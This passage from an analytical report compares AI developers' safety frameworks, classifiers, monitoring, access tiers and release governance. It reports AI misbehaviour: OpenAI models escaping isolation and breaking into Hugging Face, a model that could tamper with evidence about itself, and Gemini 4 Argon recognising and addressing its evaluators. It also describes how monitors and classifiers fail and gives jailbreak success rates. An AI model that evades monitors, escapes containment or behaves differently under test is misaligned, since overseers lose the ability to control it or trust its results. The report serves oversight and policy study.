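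xAI's limit of 1 in 20 leaves less room for judgement. The company set a second limit for dishonesty, under which the model must lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a public test of whether models knowingly make false statements under pressure.

### What a limit of 5% means

Suppose a model answers 5% of forbidden requests and each try is independent. The chance that all *n* tries fail is 0.95ⁿ. For 14 tries this is 0.49, so someone who tries 14 times will succeed at least once about half the time.

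| Share of forbidden requests answered | Tries for an even chance of one answer | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

In practice, attempts are not independent. If the model always answers the same 50 of 1,000 questions and never answers the rest, asking again doesn't help, and the danger depends on which 50 it answers. If someone finds a jailbreak that works on most questions, an average measured without it will greatly understate the danger.

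A single answer is also not enough to build a weapon. If a project needed ten separate answers and the model answered 5% of requests, getting them all would take 200 tries on average, and every refusal would give the developer a chance to notice. If the developer closed the account after one refusal in five, each try would have a 5% chance of success and a 19% chance of ending in closure (one-fifth of the 95% that fail). The user would then have about a 21% chance of getting even one answer before losing the account (5 ÷ 24), and less than one chance in a million of getting all ten. With three accounts, the chance of getting at least one answer would rise to about half. The answer rate is 5% throughout, so most of the protection in this example comes from closing accounts and stopping people from opening new ones, which xAI's percentage doesn't measure.

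The result also depends on who writes the questions. A model that answers 20 of 100 difficult requests has a rate of 20%. If the company adds 400 requests that any model would refuse, the rate falls to 4% and the model passes, although it is no safer.

A fixed limit still has advantages. A company can't easily reinterpret a published number when a launch date approaches, and outsiders with the same questions can repeat the test. A fixed limit is also good at catching a new version that is worse than the last. But it can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because it counts a harmless slip the same as an answer that gives a weapon maker information they lacked.

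### The case for an argument

The October 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* is based on the view that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It proposes the safety case as one way to produce and communicate that explanation. A safety case can include a percentage, but the developer also has to explain why it matters.

How good the safeguards must be also depends on the setting in which the model is deployed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". If Heron answers 5% of forbidden biology questions, that may be tolerable in a service for twelve vetted laboratories but reckless in a free chatbot with millions of users. A single limit for both would therefore be too strict for the laboratories or too loose for the public.

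Anthropic prefers arguments partly because it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. An argument can change as the methods improve. The company concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks the best remedy would probably be to have third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

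Without outside review, a company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it persuasive. OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 that are meant to counter this incentive from inside the company, although they apply to training runs rather than release. According to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them within weeks.

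Before a team starts or continues a run, it must write a safety case that covers training the model to behave as intended, containing it in an isolated environment, and monitoring it while it runs. Someone else then writes a dissent report, identifying holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, each of whom can veto the run.

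Approval isn't final. 卜 reports that a run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check its claims. After a serious misalignment incident, researchers run experiments to find the cause, and OpenAI publishes the conclusions.

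The dissent report is probably the most useful of these ideas. OpenAI's 2025 standard for release requires the Safeguards Report to mention notable limitations, but it doesn't assign anyone to argue that the safeguards are inadequate. The internal panel may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

### What counts as evidence

Most developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which people or other models attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. A bug bounty pays a wider group for the weaknesses they find. Neither method can prove that no weakness exists. If 20 skilled people find nothing in a week, that is good evidence that no easy attack exists, but weaker evidence that someone with six months would fail. OpenAI therefore lists "success per resources" as a measure, meaning how much effort a successful attack took.

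OpenAI groups the evidence under three claims that a developer could make about malicious users:

- People can't get the dangerous help from the model. Red-team results, jailbreak tests and bounty results bear on this, as does the number of jailbreaks that turned up in earlier releases.
- Monitoring will stop misuse before it causes unacceptable harm. The evidence includes the share of harmful exchanges that the monitors catch, the share of their alarms that are correct, how fast staff respond and how long it takes to fix a new jailbreak.
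- The people who have access won't use it for severe harm. A developer can support this with identity checks and with what it learns from widening access gradually.

OpenAI must address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these claims. It describes the measures as illustrations, not a checklist, so readers of the framework can't tell which ones a given model must pass.

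Google accepts much the same evidence, including automated tests, red-teaming and research into how attacks might unfold. Experts estimate what this evidence doesn't cover, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Even good tests of a classifier don't measure that number, and the final estimate of risk can depend on it as much as on the classifier.

Anthropic promises red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence (information about what attackers are trying). It also plans to improve its internal red-teaming until it is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined. This would be a demanding standard, and a company could check it by counting, unlike a standard such as "strong argument". However, it is part of Anthropic's plan for the research-automation threshold, and the company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as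 public targets rather than hard commitments.

Developers need different evidence when the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI suggests training an AI agent to misbehave, or having a red-teamer pretend to be one, and checking whether the monitors detect the misbehavior. It also suggests "canary evaluations", which test a model against a simpler, weaker version of the real security controls. If the model can't get past these, OpenAI has some reason to trust the stronger ones. Anthropic warns that by the time a model reaches its research-automation threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment. A deceptive model could tamper with the evidence about itself, so Anthropic recommends that the analysis consider whether much of the key evidence is suspect.

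### How the layers work together

The layers act in turn. A classifier may block a request before the main model sees it, the model may refuse, another classifier may cut off the answer, and monitoring may later lead the developer to close the account. Coulton reported that OpenAI's strategy in December 2025 was to reduce cyber risk through a "layered safety stack" of this kind.

How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose the model answers 5% of dangerous requests and the classifier, tested separately, misses 4%. If the failures are unrelated, only 0.2% get past both (0.05 × 0.04). If the classifier misses only requests that the model also answers, 4% get past both, which is twenty times as many. A developer therefore learns little about the whole system from separate scores and has to attack the layers together.

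Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. This list is separate from the constitution that shapes the character of its Claude models. A language model uses the list to generate many harmless and harmful exchanges in different languages and styles, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. When the company finds a new danger, it can change the list and generate new examples without retraining the main model.

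In its current policy, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust" as its first ones, but gives no figure. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from January 2025, has the nearest public figures. Anthropic's researchers first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked across all the test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then tested an improved version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, and 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24% more computing power.

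When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public the following month, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This result is consistent with the 4.4%, because that figure came from a fixed set of generated attacks, whereas the participants could learn from each failure and try something else.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from January 2026, describes a newer design that judges each answer in the context of the conversation. Cheap classifiers screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to more expensive classifiers. This made the system 40 times cheaper to run than a version that used the full classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. The researchers reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The lower cost and low refusal rate also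 matter for safety, since a company is more likely to keep a filter running if customers hardly notice it.

OpenAI has used a similar sequence for biology. A fast classifier identifies exchanges about the subject, and a slower reasoning model checks those against a list of dangerous kinds of help. In April 2025, the company tested a reasoning monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models on 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe. The monitor caught all but four (98.7%). OpenAI cautioned that the test didn't cover people who try a new approach after being blocked, so the result has the same limitation as Anthropic's 4.4%.

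OpenAI later described a more elaborate system for monitoring its models during training and testing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The first layer inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). Suspicious activity goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

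This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Harm could also continue for as long as the time limits allow before anyone steps in. An hour may be short compared with months of work on a biological weapon, but it is a long time for an AI agent already inside someone else's network. For fast-moving cyber risks, monitoring therefore needs to be combined with controls that limit what the model can access.

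### Restricting who has access

Tiered access reduces the number of people who might attack the other safeguards. It also lets a developer relax those safeguards for people with a good reason to need the model's help. Anthropic does this by exempting trusted users from its classifiers. If Google judges the remaining risk acceptable, it can let a small number of trusted testers use a model before the usual capability assessment is complete.

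Cybersecurity is the hardest case for ordinary refusals, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether someone means to repair it or exploit it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected organisations access instead of releasing the model generally. Project Glasswing, as the initiative was called, was meant to let these organisations find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI had begun its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, offering verified users and organisations fuller use of its models for defensive work.

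OpenAI argues that there is a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before attackers catch up. If so, withholding a model from everyone would deny defenders that advantage, and giving it to them first may be safer than either a general release or none. The benefit depends on which defenders get access. Large companies can prove who they are more easily than the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software, but the volunteers' code may need the help just as much.

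Identity checks are also weak evidence of what someone will do. A verified employee may turn malicious, and a thief may take over a trusted account. A developer can respond by limiting usage, setting special terms for each customer, or continuing to monitor people it has already approved. OpenAI lists all of these as possible conditions of access.

Vetting users does not prevent a model from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI's models were running internally, with safeguards reduced for cyber testing, when they got around their isolation and broke into Hugging Face. A developer needs to contain and monitor an agent that can act independently, even when all its users are trustworthy.

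### When the weights are public

Most of these safeguards no longer apply once a developer publishes a model's weights or someone steals them. Google notes that releasing the weights may also let people remove safeguards trained into the model. If testers find a serious problem after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies already downloaded.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, the remaining protection has to come from the model's own limits, so the developer needs to test what the model could do after someone has altered it. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights can call for a new assessment, and testers should fine-tune a model (train it further) if they expect attackers to be able to. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity,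 and concluded that even this version did not reach the framework's High level. That result is a stronger basis for releasing weights than a high refusal rate, although others may later find training methods that make the model more capable.

Removing dangerous material before training could make the limits last longer. *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, and filtering did little harm to their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They were also small by frontier standards, so the result may not carry over to a model that can work out missing steps or look them up.

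A developer can also offer a model through its own service first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if the evidence is reassuring. OpenAI's framework lists gradual release to wider groups as a safeguard, and includes the release of weights among the access conditions a developer can vary. The delay gives defenders time to prepare, but its protection ends once the weights are published.

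The sufficiency standards can still apply to an open release, but they are much harder to meet. Google's policy lets the company relax its security requirements if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. For a model that has reached a misuse threshold, Google must separately find the residual risk of external deployment acceptable. Because users could remove the safeguards, Google would have to base that finding largely on something else, such as equally capable models already being public. Anthropic's recommended argument covers harm through stolen weights as well as through its products. A developer that published the weights of a model above the threshold would have to make that argument without relying on security, classifiers or monitoring.

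Heron would probably fail such a test. Its safety case depends on a biology classifier, vetted laboratories and quick repairs to new jailbreaks, and none of these would come with the downloaded weights. Its developer could remove enough of the dangerous ability to bring Heron below the threshold, or keep the weights private.

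## Who inside the company decides that a model may be released?

The standards for safeguards leave much to judgement, so it matters who decides whether a model meets them. At OpenAI the chief executive makes the final decision, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares it with one colleague. Microsoft and Amazon give the decision to senior executives, while Google doesn't name the body that makes it. All of these people work for the company that hopes to sell the model, though some are more directly involved in sales than others.

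### Anthropic

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy as a result. After approving the report, they send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback.

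Since both must approve, either could presumably block a release, but the policy doesn't say what happens if they disagree. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions, which matters when a new model is ready between Risk Reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model.

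The same officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, reviews major contracts and handles reports that someone has broken the policy. Giving one person all these jobs makes it clear whom to ask when something goes wrong. But the person who approved a release may later have to rule on whether the approval broke the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, who had a stake in the company's decisions as a co-founder and its chief science officer.

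If a marginal risk argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument tempting. However, the officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. The chief executive and the officer could conclude that their case rests mainly on Anthropic's safeguards, and then they would only have to inform the board and the Trust.

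At Anthropic, the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare that a public Risk Report redacts too much, which can trigger an external review. The policy doesn't give the Trust a similar power to declare that marginal risk played a major role.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic described the Trust's design in September 2023. The company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They had no financial stake in Anthropic, served one-year terms and would elect their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the 2023 plan, that number would grow to a majority of the board within four years.

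The Trust therefore has more influence over who runs Anthropic than over any particular release.

The Trust's direct powers over releases are narrower. Anthropic regularly briefs the trustees on training, test results and safeguards. They can request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But when the company rewrites its policy, the board approves the new text and only has to consult the Trust. The board would not need the trustees' consent to remove the Trust's right to approve marginal risk decisions, though directors elected by the Trust might be reluctant to remove it.

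One could reasonably count the Trust as an outside check. The trustees lose nothing if a release is delayed, and the chief executive can't fill the Trust with allies if the trustees choose their own successors. They also receive Risk Reports together with the internal criticism of them, so they don't have to rely on management's summary.

But Anthropic created the Trust, picked its first members and supplies most of what they know about its models. The trustees usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. The 2023 design also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Nobody outside the company can force the trustees to act or to explain why they didn't. The Trust looks most like a panel of independent directors who have little stake in the company's revenue but also no duty to answer to the public.

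The trust's strongest power, choosing directors who could replace the chief executive, might also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to bring him back. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Trustees who tried to stop a launch by changing the board could face similar pressure from employees and investors, although the OpenAI dispute wasn't about a particular release.

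### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group receives the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group makes the final decision on some preliminary questions. For example, it approves the descriptions of how severe harm might occur, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

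Under OpenAI's framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including those on release, and accepts any residual risk. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, since the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Nothing in the framework would prevent a chair who kept recommending against launches from losing the post within a year.

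The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review release decisions and require reports from leadership. The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This gives directors an explicit power to overrule the chief executive, which Anthropic's policy doesn't give its board in the ordinary case. In February 2025, OpenAI said that the committee could also delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. But OpenAI's framework doesn't require the committee's approval before a release, and the committee can use its power to delay one only if it learns of the problem in time.

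The committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the committee, it said he would attend meetings of the company's own board as a non-voting observer. Christiano has evaluated frontier models for the US government and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. A committee member who doesn't vote on the company's business has less reason to worry about its revenue, but also has less influence over how it is run.

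OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group, as well as the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore find out that leadership had overruled the group. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but not the group's recommendation.

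OpenAI's compliance document adds a written justification for accepting the risks, including foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. For example, if the justification for releasing Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, depended on only vetted laboratories having access, a plan to release it publicly should prompt a new assessment. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee these risks. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions, so it adds an overseer in Europe but does not change the chief executive's role.

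These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI has been rewriting them since August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is also introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, so more of the important decisions may come before anyone proposes a release. The September 2026 guidelines already let the head of safety veto a training run, but the 2025 framework doesn't let that person veto a release.

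### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

An advisory group depends on the staff who run the tests and write the reports, and OpenAI reorganised them in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president role.

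The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which summarised the report, OpenAI had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock-market listing.

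OpenAI disputed this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The newspaper had not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that OpenAI has put different people in charge of different risks, so much of their disagreement is about whether those people still count as a team.

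Constantin's main criticism was that no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI could answer that Jain does. Someone needs that view because the risks overlap. OpenAI says in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get past the controls the company uses to track every other risk. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity might each judge their own part correctly and still miss this.

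Merging safety with research may help safety staff hear about problems sooner if they work closely with researchers. But if the head of safety reports to someone who must also deliver new models, bad news passes through a person with a reason to play it down. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the reporting shows which effect is stronger.

### Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

If a model has reached one of Google's capability levels, Google releases it only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. At a Critical level, this function also considers the safety case. The framework doesn't specify who belongs to it or whom it answers to. One short paragraph on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating concerns. The February 2025 version named three internal councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety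 Council, that might approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. An outsider can't tell from the current text whether a safety council could stop a launch or whether a product executive could overrule it.

Microsoft's 2025 framework gives the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive test results from before and after staff add safeguards, along with a recommendation. The recommendation must include an argument that the risk is now low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out what the model could do. Because their job is governance, they have less responsibility for sales than a chief executive, although they still work for the same company. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversee the process.

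When testers at Amazon find that a model exceeds a critical threshold, they report it to the senior vice-president whose team developed it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards before deployment and review the evidence that the safeguards work before deciding whether to launch. This process involves the security chief early, but also the executive who may have the most to lose from a delay. The 2025 text doesn't specify whose view would prevail if the two disagreed.

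Meta's framework involves leaders from several disciplines but creates no post like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. xAI says it intends to assign an owner to each major risk, but it leaves unclear whether the person who has to reduce a risk would also have the authority to stop a release.

The rows for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI in the table describe their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Who decides | Who else can block or reverse the decision | Does the decision maker answer for revenue? |
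|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive does |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee | Board | The chief executive does |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed governance function | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Board has general oversight | Not directly |
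| Amazon | Senior leadership | Not stated | Some of them probably do |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | Not stated | Some of them probably do |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### How staff can report a breach

If executives ignore the procedure, employees are likely to notice first. Anthropic has the most detailed process for employees to report concerns. They can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or by name, and can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

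Anthropic promises to investigate complaints promptly, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter, even on complaints it couldn't substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

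Employees have little use for a reporting channel if they don't know what their company decided, so Anthropic shares the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. An engineer who knows that a safeguard is switched off can then compare that with the report's description of the safeguard.

OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about a violation or about how the company applies its framework. It promises to track and investigate these reports and to correct any problems it confirms, but leaves the details to a separate Raising Concerns Policy. The framework itself doesn't require the company to tell the board about complaints. Microsoft employees can use the company's existing reporting channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation. Under xAI's framework, employees can report concerns about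 imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

Regardless of these promises, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees who work on managing the most serious risks. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and, in most cases, share such reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

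### Should leaders be able to overrule their safety advisers?

Suppose Heron's safety advisers conclude, three days before the model's planned release, that its biology classifier is too weak. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive could release the model anyway unless the board stepped in. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer could withhold approval. But if the officer sided with the chief executive against the advisers, the release could proceed, and the board and the Trust would normally hear about it afterwards.

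The argument for letting one executive decide is that someone must weigh considerations that safety advisers may miss. For example, holding back a model can deny defenders a tool they need, and a flaw that worries a specialist may matter little for the model's planned use. A single decision maker is also easier to question or dismiss, whereas if five people must agree, each can later blame the others for a bad release. One person can act faster in an emergency, too.

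A chief executive who delays a release faces lost sales and impatient investors at once, but one who releases a risky model may never see it cause harm. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a chief executive who overrules the advisers will look right 99 times out of 100, and may come to trust their warnings less each time. Dismissing the executive after a disaster would do little to help the victims.

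Adding vetoes helps only if the people who hold them judge independently. If they all follow the chief executive's lead, the company gets no extra protection. If three reviewers each miss 30% of unsafe releases and wrongly block 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, giving each a veto would let only 2.7% of unsafe releases through (0.3³) but wrongly block about 27% of safe ones (1 − 0.9³). That many false alarms would be hard to justify for ordinary software, but a delay of a few weeks may be worth it for a model that could help kill thousands of people.

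A company can keep its chief executive accountable for releases and still give a safety officer the right to refuse, so that a release needs both to agree. Anthropic's procedure, as written, comes close to this, and OpenAI's guidelines for training runs go further by giving several leaders a veto. The right to refuse is much weaker if the chief executive can replace whoever uses it. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who can remove the Responsible Scaling Officer. Requiring the board's consent for removal would make a refusal easier to sustain.

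## What can outsiders see, publish or stop?

None of the seven developers' frameworks lets anyone outside the company veto a release. Everyone who can block one works for the developer or sits on one of its governing bodies. Outsiders can still have other kinds of influence. The full range, from weakest to strongest, is the power to:

- advise the company, for instance by commenting on a draft
- test a model
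- see confidential evidence, such as results from unreleased models
- publish a disagreement with the company's conclusions
- delay or block the release

The order isn't strict. A tester can find a jailbreak without seeing any confidential evidence, and a reviewer can read hundreds of confidential pages without running a test. But outsiders depend on the company to act on what they find unless they can publish it, which lets customers, employees and legislators respond too.

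The table gives the strongest role an outsider has at each company. The rows for xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta describe their 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Strongest role for an outsider | Does the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Read a confidential Risk Report and publish a disagreement | Yes, in some circumstances |
| OpenAI | Examine internal evidence and publish a disagreement, within limits | No, it depends on separate agreements |
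| Google DeepMind | Test a model and publish the findings | No |
| xAI | Read unredacted safety documents | No |
| Microsoft | Test a model | No |
| Amazon | Test a model | No |
| Meta | Advise on threats and help with testing | No |

Most of the companies use permissive language about outsiders, which a company could follow without admitting any testers. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate a model's abilities or attack its safeguards if it thinks the deployment warrants it and good testers are available. Microsoft involves qualified outside experts where it considers this appropriate, and Meta consults specialists when it works out how an attack might unfold. xAI says it may show unredacted documents to qualified red teams or government agencies.

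Google DeepMind went a little further in February 2025, saying it aimed to share information with government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. An official who received such a warning would still need a separate legal power to act on it.

### Testing by governments and specialists

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both formerly called AI safety institutes, test models by agreement with the developers. In answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private evaluators including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, as well as the final launch candidates.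 Early access is valuable because the company can still change the model.

OpenAI reports the assessors' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models. The public therefore sees only the results OpenAI chooses to include, unless the assessors have a right to publish their findings themselves.

Government testers can draw on classified knowledge that private testers lack, and they don't depend on developers for funding. But under a voluntary arrangement, they can't require access or delay a launch. If the government institute in the Heron example needed three weeks to test the model and the developer allowed one, the institute could object but couldn't make the developer wait.

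Private groups often assess dangers that need specialised tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI coordinated outside assessments of the model's ability to act alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and found significantly less misbehaviour than in earlier models. However, Argon's outputs also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When Apollo asked whether it was being tested, its reply included a greeting to the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" (its written reasoning). Apollo was therefore less confident that the improvement was real. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage research, so those tests could no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

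Doubts like these are hard to resolve with access to the model alone. It would help to know how the model behaves in the company's daily work and what the company's monitors have caught. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could go into the public report. METR designed the assessments to cover whole companies at regular intervals, independently of releases. They can therefore catch dangers from internal use, but a company may release a model between two assessments.

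### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic describes external review of its Risk Reports as an experiment, since there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. The company must complete a review only if a report meets two conditions together:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research.
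- The public version is "significantly redacted". It omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so readers can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

A model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not meet the first condition, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's November 2026 declaration about research automation may not meet it either, because the declaration was about expected models.

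The second condition may be easier to meet, since the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare it met without management's agreement, and employees who see the full version can press either body to act. But the condition covers only redactions, and a company can also leave evidence out of a report from the start. In an updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR noted that Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The report still relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey that it only summarised, so readers had much the same difficulty checking the argument as if that evidence had been redacted.

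The Trust can bypass both conditions by requesting a review of all or part of a report, a power Anthropic gave it in April 2026. If the trustees ask for a private review, however, the public might never read the result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not requested a review of the August 2026 report and should do so next time at the latest.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and must understand how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid. For example, Anthropic says a team would not qualify if its revenue, reputation and success depended entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies.

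The rules on conflicts of interest are more exact. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and everyone above them in its chain of command can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also can't have a family member, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic. Friendship and past employment don't disqualify anyone under these minimum rules, but Anthropic could still reject a candidate because of them.

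Suppose Anthropic's executives approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board and the Trust the same day. The external reviewers must receive it by 8 March, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, by 7 April. The executives don't have to wait for those comments, so they could approve a release on 1 March and learn five weeks later that the reviewers found the reasoning weak. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

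Anthropic gives reviewers a nearly complete report. It can withhold material only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. If it splits the report among several specialists, each section must go to at least one of them. The company also expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions. It does not promise them access to its models or raw data, or interviews with staff, so a reviewer who doubts a number in the report may have no way to recalculate it.

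The review must cover whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. Reviewers also judge the redactions, including whether any conceal something material to a disagreement. They must not disclose confidential details such as a model's size and design, but Anthropic doesn't otherwise restrict what they publish. They can also complain publicly about how the company treated them during the review.

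METR was reviewing Anthropic's work before these rules existed. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR (2026) also worked from an unredacted report when it reviewed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied a revised version on 3 March 2026, and METR expected the company to update the public version to match.

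The next review was much more critical. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing, and earlier research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic's policy did not require this review, but the company let METR publish it. That decision is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to face criticism than the wording of its policy, though future managers could be less willing.

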